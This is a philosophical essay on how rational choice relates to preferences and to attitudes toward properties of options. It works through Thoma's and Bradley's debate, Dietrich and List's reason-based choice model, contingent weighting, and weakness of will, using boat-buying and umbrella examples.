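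Thoma also points out that a preference for one fully described option leaves open whether the agent prefers it because of a given feature or in spite of it. A pattern of preferences across many options can help settle this, but the pattern is evidence of the attitude rather than the attitude itself.

Some differences between reasons do not show up in any pattern of preferences. Suppose the buyer likes a sail because its three sides are equal and has never thought about its angles. Any triangle with equal sides also has equal angles, so "the sail has equal sides" and "the sail has equal angles" are true in exactly the same possible worlds, and on Bradley's account they are one proposition. Her reason is still the equal sides, not the equal angles. As with the two woods, this makes no difference to what she should choose, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that her attitude is nothing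 but a set of preferences.

Thoma reports that Pettit takes attitudes to the properties of outcomes to explain attitudes to the outcomes *fully*, and regards this as a platitude. It may seem odd to combine this with the view that attitudes to properties reduce to patterns of preference, but punctuality suggests one way to make the claims fit. A woman's punctuality consists in her regularly arriving on time, and it still explains, to someone who doesn't know her, why she was there at nine this morning, because it places that arrival among the others. Vredenburgh thinks we can explain a choice in much the same way, by fitting it into a wider pattern. Thoma also wants to know what moved the buyer to prefer the boat.

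Pettit also used the role of properties to criticise decision theory. Phillips-Brown describes his two objections as being that decision theory lacks the structure of our desires, and that it covers only prospects, although we can also desire properties. *Pettit on Preference for Prospects and Properties* (Dreier 2005) addresses both. Phillips-Brown counts Dreier among the philosophers who explain wanting in terms of preference, and evidently does not think Pettit's objections defeat that approach.

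In decision theory's defence, matched comparisons between boats can stand in for an attitude to mahogany, at least as far as choice is concerned. This largely answers the complaint about objects, but the complaint about structure is harder to answer. Jeffrey's averaging rule derives the value of owning a mahogany boat from the values of sound and leaky ones. Pettit's platitude goes in the other direction, deriving a particular boat's value from its features, and Jeffrey's rule doesn't explain why a sound mahogany boat is worth 8 and not 5.

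Another option is to keep prospects as the objects and make the evaluation partial. Phillips-Brown discusses theories of wanting that give one person several value functions, such as one for bready, cheesy food and another for brothy soups with noodles. We could give the buyer a function for looks alone, on which any mahogany boat scores 2 and any pine boat scores 0. "I own a mahogany boat" then scores 2 however many mahogany boats leak, because leaks don't affect looks. This is a natural way to spell out Thoma's remark that the wood counts in a boat's favour as far as aesthetics are concerned. But a score for looks is not an overall judgement, so it is not a preference in the judgementalist's sense. A judgementalist who takes this option can answer Thoma's point that properties are the wrong kind of object for preferences, but concedes her other point, that overall judgements rest on partial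 attitudes.

The restatement is also harder to maintain if preferences are judgements that an agent has actually made. Thoma's buyer may never have compared two boats that differ only in their wood, in which case her liking cannot consist in a pattern of such judgements. We might say that it consists in the judgements she *would* make. Thoma considers a similar proposal about relevance, that a feature is relevant to a decision if including it would change the agent's judgements. She objects that internalism requires an agent to establish this by reasoning from the attitudes she already has, which she cannot do. And if the proposal is limited to judgements the agent has already made about more detailed descriptions, she must have already done the work that a simpler description was meant to save her.

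The objection seems weaker for mahogany than for relevance in general. The buyer can imagine two sound boats, one of each wood, and ask herself which she would rather have. But she would presumably answer by consulting her liking for mahogany, so the liking must have existed before the judgement.

The dispute over explanation also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose the buyer judges ten pairs of boats and picks the mahogany one in nine of them. If her liking for mahogany is just the pattern in her preferences, we can still say the tenth judgement is out of line with the rest. But suppose she misjudges every pair in the same way and picks pine in all ten. Thoma can say that she likes mahogany and has made ten mistakes, whereas someone who identifies the liking with the pattern has to say that she doesn't like mahogany. If Bradley wants to call her preferences irrational for failing to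 reflect her attitudes to properties, he needs her liking for mahogany to be something more than those preferences.

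## How does an agent get from properties to an overall ranking?

If the buyer's liking for mahogany is something more than her preferences between boats, it may help explain how she forms those preferences. To rank the boats, she has to decide which of their features to consider and then weigh those features against one another. Decision theorists have written far more about the weighing, but Thoma's first argument against judgementalism is about which features to consider.

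### Deciding what to consider

An agent can go wrong before weighing any properties, as in Thoma's umbrella case, where someone ignores the weather despite thinking it highly relevant. Suppose a commuter thinks only about keeping his hands free, so he prefers to leave the umbrella at home and does so. His choice follows his preferences, but Thoma holds that it is irrational unless it happens to match the one he would have made after considering everything he takes to be relevant.

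The commuter has to describe his options before he can consult his preferences, and some descriptions are better than others. According to Thoma, Bradley's book treats the choice of description as a trade-off, because a long description takes more effort to evaluate, while a short one may omit something the right choice depends on. The commuter has made this trade-off badly, and Thoma asks what kind of failing this could be if it is not a failing of rationality.

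A judgementalist would want to state the norm he broke in terms of preferences. Bradley's book counts a feature as relevant if the choice is sensitive to the probabilities or utilities that one might reasonably assign to it. Suppose that carrying the umbrella has a desirability of −1 in any weather, and that leaving it at home has a desirability of −10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Leaving it is then better only if the probability of rain is below 10%. Rain is relevant by this test because reasonable probabilities of rain fall both above and below 10%, but the colour of the umbrella's handle is not, because no probability we assign to it changes which option is better.

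But this test required us to include rain in the calculation, which a short description was meant to avoid. Thoma's objection to defining relevance by what the agent *would* judge also applies here, because the commuter may be unable to work out from his current attitudes what he would judge.

The judgementalist could reply that the commuter may believe that thinking about rain would change his mind, and that he can reason from that belief. An internalist would be satisfied with a norm that required him to consider anything he believes would change his mind. But if he believes this about rain because he knows he hates getting wet, he is already relying on an attitude to a property. Even if he believes it only from experience of similar decisions, the norm is about his beliefs, not his preferences, so it doesn't support the claim that only preferences constrain choice.

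On Thoma's own account, an agent starts with judgements about which properties of his situation matter and which of them matter more. He uses these judgements to describe his options, taking into consideration the effort involved, and only then ranks them. Since he can consult his judgements of relevance before he has described any options to compare, those judgements cannot be preferences between options.

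Bradley calls this argument compelling. He thinks that some norms for describing a decision, such as the ideal of considering everything that is in fact relevant, go beyond internal rationality. But he accepts that rationality requires agents to include any contingency they consider more than marginally relevant, and that someone can obey the Choice Principle while ignoring this requirement. For an internalist, agents' "available options" are the options as they conceive them, so their preferences may depend on how they have described those options. Bradley concludes that the Choice Principle needs to be supplemented with an account of framing rather than replaced.

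So Bradley and Thoma agree that the commuter is irrational but disagree about which principle he has violated. Bradley thinks he has satisfied the Choice Principle but broken a separate norm of framing. Thoma thinks he has broken the Choice Principle itself, because she takes his preferences to reflect everything he judges relevant, including the rain he forgot about.

### Adding up weighted scores

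Suppose that the buyer has settled on price, longevity and speed as the features to consider. The simplest way to combine them is *additive multi-attribute utility*, a standard tool of decision analysis. She scores each boat on each attribute, multiplies each score by a weight for that attribute, and adds the results:

U(boat) = w₁ × price score + w₂ × longevity score + w₃ × speed score,

where the weights sum to 1. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100 and the weights are 0.5 for price, 0.3 for longevity and 0.2 for speed. A high price score means a cheap boat.

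| | Price (0.5) | Longevity (0.3) | Speed (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | 40 | 60 | 100 | 58 |
| Yawl | 60 | 90 | 30 | 63 |
| Catboat | 100 | 30 | 10 | 61 |

The yawl comes first, although it is neither the cheapest boat nor the fastest. If we change the weights to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the cutter scores 64, the yawl 60 and the catboat 52. Price has the largest weight both times, but the cutter moves from last place to first. So if a buyer knows only that price matters most to her, her attitudes do not yet settle which boat is best. For her reasons to support one ranking before she has worked it out, as Thoma believes they often do, her attitudes must be much more definite.

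The weights are also easy to misunderstand, because their meaning depends on the range each score covers. Suppose that a price score of 0 stands for 30,000 dollars and 100 for 10,000, while a speed score of 0 stands for 4 knots and 100 for 9 knots. The weight of 0.5 then means that saving 20,000 dollars adds 50 points to a boat's total, and the weight of 0.2 means that an extra 5 knots adds 20. She would therefore pay 8,000 dollars for those 5 knots, or 1,600 dollars a knot. If she rescaled the price scores to run only from 22,000 to 18,000 dollars, the weight on price would have to fall relative to the others to keep the same rate of exchange. So "Price matters more to me than speed" has a clear meaning only if she specifies how much money and how much speed she is comparing.

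Adding up scores also requires the attributes to be independent in a certain sense. With three or more attributes that all make a difference, the main condition is that the buyer's ranking of combinations of some attributes must not depend on the levels of the others, so long as those levels are the same for both boats. If she prefers a cheap, slow boat to an expensive, fast one when both will last ten years, she must also prefer it when both will last thirty. (For gambles the condition is stricter. She must also be indifferent between an even chance of a boat that is cheap and fast or one that is expensive and slow, and an even chance of a boat that is cheap and slow or one that is expensive and fast.)

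Cases that break even the weaker condition are easy to find. Suppose the buyer wants to be able to get home when the wind drops, and either oars or an engine would do. Having one of them is worth 6 to her and having both is worth 7, while the engine adds 3 to the cost on the same scale. The engine is worth buying for a boat without oars, since 6 − 3 = 3 is better than 0, but not for a boat with oars, since 7 − 3 = 4 is worse than 6. She has little use for a second way of getting home. No additive formula can give both results, because it would add the same score for oars to both sides of the comparison, which can't reverse it.

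An analyst could repair the formula by replacing the oars and the engine with a single property, the ability to get home in a calm, much as Thoma deals with tacky mahogany by introducing more complex properties. The repair works if such interactions are few. If a boat either has or lacks each of ten properties, a buyer who adds up their values needs only ten weights, but a buyer for whom any property might interact with any other may have to rank 1,024 combinations.

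### Weighing bundles of properties

Franz Dietrich and Christian List have developed a model that allows interactions of this kind. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), they take as basic a *weighing relation*, which ranks whole bundles of properties and need not assign any weight to a single property. They also let the set of properties that the agent considers vary from one occasion to another. The properties that affect her preferences on a given occasion are her motivating reasons, and in *Where do preferences come from?* (2013) they also call these properties "motivationally salient". If M is the set of salient properties, the agent weakly prefers x to y when her weighing relation ranks

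{properties in M that x has} at least as high as {properties in M that y has}.

Their example is a choice among four cakes, in which the only properties that can become salient are sweetness and healthiness. The agent's weighing relation puts the bundle of both properties first, healthiness alone second, sweetness alone third, and the empty bundle last. This one relation gives her a ranking of the cakes for each set of properties she might consider:

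| Salient properties | Ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweet, healthy | Sweet and healthy; plain and healthy; sweet and unhealthy; plain and unhealthy |
| Sweet | The two sweet cakes tie above the two plain ones |
| Healthy | The two healthy cakes tie above the two unhealthy ones |
| None | All four tie |

An agent who considers only sweetness prefers the sweet, unhealthy cake to the plain, healthy one. If healthiness also becomes salient, perhaps because she has had gallstones, her preference reverses. She need not have learned anything new about the cakes, and her way of weighing the properties has not changed. Dietrich and List hold this weighing relation fixed, whereas standard decision theory holds fixed an agent's preferences between fully described outcomes and lets new information change only her preferences between uncertain prospects.

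They show that two conditions characterise agents of this kind:

- The agent is indifferent between two alternatives that have exactly the same salient properties.
- If more properties become salient, but neither of two alternatives has any of the new ones, her preference between those two stays the same.

Suppose that whenever two sets of properties can each be the salient set, the set of properties they share can be too. Then an agent meets both conditions if and only if a single weighing relation generates all her rankings.

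The second condition is more doubtful. Dietrich and List consider a man who prefers dinner at McDonald's to dinner at an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. The property of serving Bordeaux wine then becomes salient to him, which makes him more sophisticated about food, and he switches to the vegan restaurant. Neither place serves wine, so he seems to violate the condition. They reply that the example leaves out a second property, sophisticated food, which the vegan restaurant has and which must have become salient along with the wine.

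This is plausible for the restaurants, but one could answer almost any counterexample by adding an unnoticed property. Dietrich and List consider the related worry that their model might explain any behaviour. They answer that it makes testable predictions once we add hypotheses about which properties can be salient, when they become salient, or how the agent weighs them. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, an agent can sort the alternatives into no more than eight levels, because three properties have only eight possible combinations. The model's testability therefore depends largely on the added hypotheses, which they point out is normal in science.

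Strengthening the second condition brings us closer to weighted scores. The agent's preference must now also stay the same when *both* alternatives have the new properties. Given a somewhat richer set of possible salient sets, her weighing relation is then *separable*, which means that adding the same further property to two bundles never changes their order. Additive weighing is a special case. Dietrich and List illustrate it with an agent who gives a weight of 2 to health care being available to everyone and 1 to its being cheap for her, so she prefers universal, expensive care to care that is cheap for her but not available to everyone.

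They do not require separability, because they want to allow the effect of one property to depend on which others are present. But they note that we can say without qualification that a property counts for or against the alternatives that have it only if separability holds. An attitude to a property, such as the one Thoma's buyer has to mahogany, is unqualified in this way. The general model therefore keeps the step from properties to preferences by giving up the assumption that the agent has stable attitudes to single properties. The buyer with the oars and the engine has a ranking of bundles, but we cannot describe her attitude to engines without mentioning the oars.

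### When the weighing relation goes in a circle

An agent's preferences can be transitive on every occasion while the weighing relation behind them is not. Dietrich and List imagine a market with three cars, each with two of three attractive properties. A Hummer is fast and big, a Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and a hybrid is big and environmentally friendly. When all three properties are salient, the agent is indifferent between the cars. When only two are salient, she likes best the car with both, and ranks the others as follows:

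- If speed and size are salient, she ranks the Beetle above the hybrid, so speed outweighs size.
- If size and friendliness to the environment are salient, she ranks the Hummer above the Beetle, so size outweighs friendliness to the environment.
- If speed and friendliness to the environment are salient, she ranks the hybrid above the Hummer, so friendliness to the environment outweighs speed.

Each of these rankings is consistent, but together they show that she weighs the single properties in a circle. She can miss this because no car on the market has only one of the properties. If the market also offered one car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only environmentally friendly, she would have to rank those three when all three properties were salient, and a transitive ranking would break the circle. Dietrich and List prove more generally that if every possible bundle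 of properties is the exact set of properties of some alternative, an agent who meets their two conditions has a transitive weighing relation.

So a consistent ranking of the available options is weak evidence that the agent weighs their properties sensibly. The circle could also show up in her choices if each comparison changed which properties were salient to her. Comparing the Beetle with the hybrid might make her think of speed and size, comparing the hybrid with the Hummer might make her think of speed and the environment, and comparing the Hummer with the Beetle might make her think of size and the environment. She would then prefer the Beetle to the hybrid, the hybrid to the Hummer and the Hummer to the Beetle.

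### Caring about the context and being distracted by it

The properties that matter to an agent can depend on the context as well as the option. *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), which Dietrich and List later extended into *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016), describes guests choosing from a basket of fruit at a dinner party. Pauline likes large fruit, but her first concern is not to take the last fruit of its kind, so she takes an apple when the basket holds two small apples and one big banana. Being the last of its kind is a relational property, because it depends on what else is in the basket.

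William makes the same choice as Pauline. But if we add a small chocolate-covered pear to the basket, the smell makes him forget about politeness and he takes the banana, while Pauline still takes an apple. William can have the same weighing relation as Pauline, since the chocolate only removes politeness from the properties he considers.

An observer who saw only the first basket could not tell William and Pauline apart. Dietrich and List use such cases to argue that an accurate account of an agent's psychology matters for predicting their choices in new situations, even when a simpler account fits their choices so far. They suggest that a shift in what is salient, like William's, often goes with limited rationality, while concern for the context, like Pauline's, is often a sophisticated form of rationality.

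The model describes William's choice but doesn't settle whether politeness *ought* to have counted. Dietrich and List apply the model to such normative questions by replacing the properties that are salient to the agent with the ones that should be. An agent can then go wrong by considering the wrong properties or by weighing the right ones badly. If William still thinks that politeness matters, forgetting it is a mistake of the first sort. The commuter's mistake looks similar, but rain is less clearly one of the properties that an agent weighs in the model.

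### Is rain one of the properties?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2023), in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, sees their theory as multi-attribute utility under a new name, usefully extended so that the attributes can change from one decision to the next. He does not object to it as an account of preferences, but he doubts that it is an account of reasons, because it does not explain what it is for a property to be *selected*, his term for being considered by the agent.

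Suppose you prefer a cup of coffee to a cup of peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. We would predict your preference correctly if we said that the only selected property was the colour of the cup and that you ranked red above blue, even though colour is not one of your reasons.

Serving the coffee in the blue cup would expose the mistake, and Dietrich and List's emphasis on new situations suggests they could answer this way. But this is only a way to find out which properties an agent has selected, and Schwarz wants to know what makes it true that she has selected them. He suggests that Dietrich and List could define the selected properties as those that are reasons for the agent's preferences. They could not then use selected properties to explain what reasons are, and it would be unclear why attention should have anything to do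 with selection.

A theory of attention could define "selected" without using the notion of a reason. *Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer 2021) reviews psychological research in which stimuli attract attention because they contrast strongly with their surroundings, are surprising or are prominent. In the models of economic choice it describes, such attention can distract people from their goals and from relevant attributes of the options. If "selected" means "salient" in this sense, some selected properties will be distractions. It would be odd to call all the selected properties the agent's reasons, at least if reasons are supposed to make sense of her choice from her own point of view.

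Schwarz's other objection also uses an umbrella. Rain is a good reason to carry one, but an analyst would not list rain as an attribute to be scored unless you had some basic desire for it. Suppose we describe the alternatives fully enough to include everything you care about. It is raining in both. In one, you carry the umbrella, your arm is in a slightly awkward position, and you stay warm and dry. In the other, your hands are free, and you get cold and wet. You prefer the first because you stay warm and dry.

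Rain is a fact about the *state* of the world, which determines how the things an agent cares about depend on what she does. Schwarz concludes that reasons have two roles. Some are features that ultimately matter to the agent, such as warmth, and these explain her preferences between fully described outcomes. Others are facts that suggest an option will bring about what matters to her. He thinks Dietrich and List model only the first role, and that Itai Sher's *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons* (2019) tries to model the second.

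Schwarz tentatively links the two by suggesting that a reason in either role makes a difference to value or expected value. For example, if the commuter thinks the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home is worth −3 and carrying it is worth −1, so carrying it is better by 2. If he learns that it is raining, carrying it is better by 9. If he learns that it will stay dry, carrying it is worse by 1. Rain is therefore a strong reason to carry the umbrella, even though he gives no value, good or bad, to rain itself.

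Schwarz's distinction also complicates Thoma's umbrella argument. The commuter needs no further attitude to rain, because he can work out that rain is relevant from his belief that it would make him wet and his dislike of being wet. His case does show that he broke a norm of framing, but his dislike of being wet, rather than his judgement that rain matters, resembles the buyer's liking for mahogany. A buyer who forgot to consider speed, which she values for its own sake, would be a clearer example of overlooking a property one cares about.

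### Do people have one set of weights?

Both the additive formula and the weighing relation represent something stable in the agent, so she should weigh the same properties in the same way however we ask the question. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, the psychologists Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) found that people weigh properties differently depending on how they are asked.

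They compared choosing with *matching*, in which a person fills in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. With the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, our buyer would say that the cutter matches the yawl at 20,000 dollars, because that price would raise the cutter's price score from 40 to 50 and its total to 63. The cutter actually costs 22,000 dollars, so we can infer that she prefers the yawl without asking her to choose.

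One of their problems concerned two programmes to reduce traffic casualties in Israel. Programme X would leave 500 casualties a year and cost 55 million dollars, and programme Y would leave 570 and cost 12 million. When people chose between the two, 67% took X. Other people saw the problem with one of the four numbers missing and supplied the number that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of these answers implied a preference for X.

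X prevents 70 more casualties than Y for an extra 43 million dollars, or about 614,000 dollars each. Most of the people who chose were willing to have the ministry pay that, but nearly everyone who matched gave an answer that implied it was too much. Different people did the two tasks, so we can't conclude that any individual contradicted herself. But it is hard to believe that the two groups just happened to value preventing casualties so differently.

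Tversky and colleagues concluded that the weight of an attribute is *contingent* on the task, and that the more important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching. Psychologists call this the *prominence effect*. In matching, participants state how much of one attribute they would exchange for another, and the experimenters derive from the answer which option is better. The effect therefore does not by itself show a gap between what people judge and what they choose, because the participants were not asked which option is better.

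Later work suggests that some kinds of judgement follow the same pattern as choices, so the division is not between judgement and choice. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, asked people to compare options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. Participants favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute more often when choosing, or when judging how strongly they preferred one option to the other, than when matching the options or stating their value in money. Ratings on a scale fell in between. The judgements of strength of preference, which agreed with the choices, are about as close as an experiment comes to asking for an overall comparative judgement.

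The explanation is still open to dispute. One idea is that people tend to go by the most important attribute when asked *which* option is better, but tend to calculate when asked *how much*. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) instead traces the effect to the goal of the task. On this hypothesis, people give the most important attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. This would explain the difference between choice and matching, and it also predicts the effect in other tasks with those goals.

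The prominence effect is a problem for anyone who wants to infer an agent's weights from her answers. The traveller placed Bangkok at 0.75 by finding a lottery that was exactly as desirable as Bangkok, which is a kind of matching. If the prominence effect extends to such lotteries, the utilities we derive from her answers may not reproduce the ranking she would give if we asked her which city she preferred. Bradley treats comparisons as more basic than numbers, so he has some reason to trust the direct answer. But choosing by the most important attribute is also an easy way to avoid a difficult trade-off, which matching forces her to make.

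Thoma's view requires an agent's reasons to support a ranking before the agent has compared the options. If someone would pay 400,000 dollars to prevent a casualty when she matches options and 700,000 when she chooses between them, one of these answers may be a mistake about what she cares about, or her attitudes may not be precise enough to fix a figure between the two. Thoma allows for such indeterminacy when attitudes are vague, but expects it to be less common than the gaps that judgementalists recognise wherever an agent has made no judgement. Contingent weighting gives some reason to expect indeterminacy often in choices like the one between a cheaper boat and a faster one, where the ranking depends on the rate of exchange between price and speed.

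## Should an agent act on an overall judgement that misrepresents what it cares about?

When a choice involves trade-offs, it is hard to show that the buyer's verdict gets her own attitudes wrong. Thoma therefore argues from the case of the sloop and the ketch, where everything the buyer cares about favours the sloop but she judges the ketch better. Thoma's argument that she should still buy the sloop goes like this:

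1. An overall judgement sums up the buyer's subjective reasons and does not add to them.
2. What she rationally ought to choose depends on her subjective reasons.
3. Those reasons favour the sloop.
4. So she ought to choose the sloop, and judging the ketch better does not change this.

A diner who adds up her bill to 40 dollars when the items come to 60 still owes 60. If an overall judgement were a further reason, on top of the attitudes to outcomes that it sums up, someone considering buying a boat could strengthen the case for it just by concluding in its favour.

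Verdicts can still provide some evidence. Suppose the buyer inspected both boats last month and has forgotten the details, but remembers that she preferred the ketch. She would be sensible to rely on that memory, because her verdict probably reflected reasons she had at the time. But she no longer needs the verdict as evidence once she has the reasons themselves in mind, and in Thoma's case she has all of them in mind.

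The second premise is more contentious. A judgementalist could say that what rationality requires of the buyer also depends on her verdict, because someone who ignores her own verdict is at odds with herself. Thoma agrees that the buyer has made an error of reasoning, so that even if she takes the sloop, her mental processes are not fully rational, although her choice is. Thoma denies only that this error could make it rational to buy the ketch.

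### Two ways to keep the Choice Principle

A judgementalist could concede that the buyer fully ought to buy the sloop and still try to keep the Choice Principle, with preferences understood as judgements, for example by restricting it to people whose overall judgements are correct. The principle would then not apply to the buyer until she changes her mind, and perhaps nothing she does before then can count as rational. Thoma thinks this exaggerates the buyer's predicament, since one of the two boats is plainly the right one for her.

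The restriction also makes the principle redundant. Whenever the restricted principle applies, it recommends what a correct judgement would favour. We could instead say that people should always choose what a correct judgement would favour, whatever they have actually judged. This gives the same advice in those cases and also covers the buyer. The judgementalist might answer that people can follow the simpler rule only by making a judgement and hoping that it is correct. That is true, but people can also follow the rule "Pay what you owe" only by judging what they owe, and we do not replace that rule with "Pay what you think you owe".

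The judgementalist could instead say that the Choice Principle uses a narrower "ought", which concerns acting well given the judgements one has formed, whether or not those judgements are rational. In this sense the buyer ought to buy the ketch, even though she ought to buy the sloop to be fully rational. Thoma finds it hard to see what this narrower "ought" could be, and would rather not add another sense of the word.

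We sometimes assess people in roughly this way. If a student copies a number wrongly and then calculates correctly from it, an examiner may give her marks for method. But nobody would tell her that, in a sense, she ought to write down the wrong answer. The narrower "ought" makes much more sense as a way of grading one step in the buyer's thinking than as advice about which boat to buy.

### Changing what "prefer" means

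Thoma proposes keeping the wording of the Choice Principle but taking preference to track subjective desirability. On this reading, the buyer should choose the sloop.

Suppose the buyer ranked all the boats for sale in the opposite order to the one her attitudes support. Her ranking would still be transitive, and expected desirabilities would still represent it if we reversed the sign of every desirability. On the judgement reading, she could therefore satisfy both the Rationality Hypothesis and the Choice Principle while buying the boat her attitudes support least. Checking her judgements against one another would not reveal the problem, because they are consistent.

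A drawback of the proposal is that people can be wrong about their own preferences. An analyst who asks the buyer to compare boats learns her judgements, which may not reflect her reasons. Thoma acknowledges that this makes any advice from decision theory more uncertain, but thinks such advice should come with this caveat anyway.

### Bradley's defence of the Choice Principle

Bradley replies that the buyer went wrong in how she formed her preference. He would amend the Rationality Hypothesis to also require that her ranking reflect her attitudes to properties. The Choice Principle can stay as it is, because it applies only after she has formed her preferences.

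This explains what is wrong with the buyer but not quite what she should do about it. Bradley writes that once an agent has formed her preferences in the light of the properties she considers relevant, she should choose what she most prefers. If "in the light of" means she has taken those properties into account *correctly*, this is the restricted principle again, which does not apply to our buyer. If it means only that she has tried to, Bradley's claim implies that she should buy the ketch.

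We can compare the two views by looking at what the buyer might do next, taking the Choice Principle to apply to faulty preferences as well as sound ones:

| What the buyer does | Thoma | Bradley |
|---|---|---|
| Changes her verdict and buys the sloop | She has corrected her mistake | She has corrected her mistake |
| Keeps her verdict and buys the sloop | Her reasoning is faulty but her choice is rational | Her preference is faulty and her choice violates the Choice Principle |
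| Keeps her verdict and buys the ketch | Her reasoning is faulty and her choice is irrational | Her preference is faulty but her choice follows the Choice Principle |

On both views, she should think again and then buy the sloop. They differ only if the seller wants an answer while she still judges the ketch better. Then she should buy the sloop according to Thoma, but the ketch according to the Choice Principle, read in Bradley's way.

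The disagreement would shrink further if a preference required both a judgement and a disposition to choose, as it does in Bradley's draft. If the buyer judged the ketch better but was disposed to take the sloop, she would not prefer the ketch, so taking the sloop would not violate the Choice Principle. In his reply to Thoma, however, Bradley says only that preferences are a type of judgement.

### Thoma's later arguments

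Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, gives further reason to think that the rationality of a choice ultimately depends on partial attitudes, such as wanting to pay less or disliking rot. Chrisoula Andreou's book *Choosing Well* argues that it also depends on whether the agent finds an option "poor", "good" or "great". Thoma replies that people form these appraisals, like preferences, from an option's features, so the appraisals can go wrong in the same way.

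One argument concerns the order of deliberation. When a choice is not straightforward, people usually form a preference between the options only near the end, after asking what counts for and against each one. They can make mistakes along the way, and Thoma thinks that their choice should then serve the attitudes they started with.

The order alone does not establish this. A jury's verdict comes at the end of a trial, and it can bind the court even if the jury weighed the evidence badly, because a legal system needs some way to end disputes. People also need to settle questions in order to act. But this is a reason not to reopen a decision when doing so would take a lot of time or effort, and the boat buyer would need only a moment to see her mistake.

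Thoma's argument from dominance avoids the question of order. Suppose two sloops differ only in price. The buyer would rather pay less, but somehow she forms a preference for the more expensive one. If rationality depended only on her preferences between whole boats, it would require her to pay extra for nothing. Andreou defends a principle that rules this out, namely that it is irrational to end up with an option that differs from an available alternative in only one respect and is worse in that respect by the agent's own standards.

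Unlike the sloop and the ketch, these boats differ only in price, so nobody can object that the buyer's attitudes might combine in some unexpected way. Preferences between options cannot be the ultimate standard, because we have to mention her attitude to price to explain what is wrong with her preference for the more expensive boat. Bradley could accept that and again blame the way she formed the preference. The case counts against him only if we share Thoma's further intuition that she should buy the cheaper boat even while she still prefers the more expensive one.

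The argument from paternalist practice is weaker, as Thoma says. Libertarian paternalists want to help people pursue their own ends without restricting their options. Economists who advise on such policies try to "purify" people's preferences by working out what people would have preferred if they had not made mistakes by their own lights. Thoma points out that this standard must be something other than people's actual preferences. But economists could be wrong to correct preferences this way. Someone who thinks preferences are the ultimate standard might also say that the economists are correcting a person's hasty preferences by appeal to her more stable ones.

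In this paper Thoma says that the agent has a *mistaken preference*, whereas in 2019 she proposed using "preference" in a sense in which the buyer prefers the sloop all along. She also allows that principles about preference can be true and useful if the preferences are not mistaken. This sounds like the restriction on the Choice Principle that she had dismissed. But under her view the buyer does not have to get her preferences in order before she can be advised, because her underlying attitudes already support buying the sloop.

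### Could she buy the sloop while judging the ketch better?

Philosophers call free and intentional action against one's own overall judgement *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Socrates denied that it was possible. Donald Davidson, whose paper of 1970 shaped the modern debate, believed that it was possible but saw why people might doubt it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, he found two plausible principles that seem to rule it out. Applied to the buyer, they are:

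- If she wants to buy the ketch more than she wants to buy the sloop, and believes that she is free to buy either, then she will buy the ketch if she intentionally buys one of them.
- If she judges that it would be better to buy the ketch, then she wants to buy the ketch more.

Together these imply that she will never intentionally buy the sloop while judging it better to buy the ketch. If so, the middle row of the table describes something that cannot happen.

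Davidson's solution is to distinguish the buyer's judgement that the ketch is better *in the light of everything she has considered* from the unqualified judgement that it is better. The encyclopedia compares someone who has made only the qualified judgement to a detective who thinks the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that Mustard did it. The two principles concern only unqualified judgements, so a weak-willed person can make the qualified judgement, never reach the unqualified one, and act otherwise. This is irrational because it breaks what Davidson calls the *principle of continence*, that we should do what we judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons.

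The distinction separates two mistakes the buyer might have made. She may see that her reasons, taken together, favour the sloop, yet conclude without qualification that the ketch is better. In that case, by Davidson's principle she should buy the sloop. Or she may have combined her reasons wrongly and think that they favour the ketch, in which case she should buy the ketch. Thoma's buyer has made the second mistake, so Davidson appears to be on the other side.

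Many philosophers think that people can also act against an unqualified judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Bratman's example of Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head the next morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain but is drinking anyway. If Sam's case is possible, as it seems to be, then a buyer could firmly judge the ketch better and still buy the sloop.

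In *The role of all things considered judgements in practical deliberation*, Henden (2006) argues that whether it is irrational to disregard an all things considered judgement depends on how we interpret such judgements. He considers Davidson's interpretation and one by Paul Grice and Judith Baker, which give different answers, and defends a combination of the two.

### The enkratic requirement

Broome (2013), in *Enkrasia*, states the demand to follow one's own verdict roughly as the requirement to intend to do what you believe you ought to do, and explains why a precise version has to be complicated. The requirement does not apply directly to the buyer's judgement that the ketch is more desirable, so we have to assume that she also concludes that she ought to buy it.

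A lot depends on the *scope* of the requirement. Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, sets out two versions, which for the buyer would be:

- **Narrow scope:** If she believes that she ought to buy the ketch, then rationality requires that she intend to buy it.
- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires that, if she believes that she ought to buy the ketch, then she intends to buy it.

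On the narrow version, believing that she ought to buy the ketch is enough to require her to intend to buy it. The wide version forbids only the combination of having that belief and lacking the intention, so she can comply by forming the intention or by giving up the belief. Broome argues for the wide version because the narrow one would let people create obligations just by believing they have them. Judging that you ought to pursue a foolish end does not give you a reason to take the means to it.

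Bradley could use the wide version to avoid telling the buyer to get the ketch. His added constraint requires her verdict to reflect her attitudes, so she has to judge the sloop better. If the Choice Principle only forbids choosing against her preference, she can satisfy both by changing her verdict and buying the sloop. He already reasons this way about the person who believes that rationality requires intransitive preferences. On this reading, he and Thoma agree about what the buyer must do, and disagree only about whether a buyer who has not changed her verdict commits a further fault by buying the sloop.

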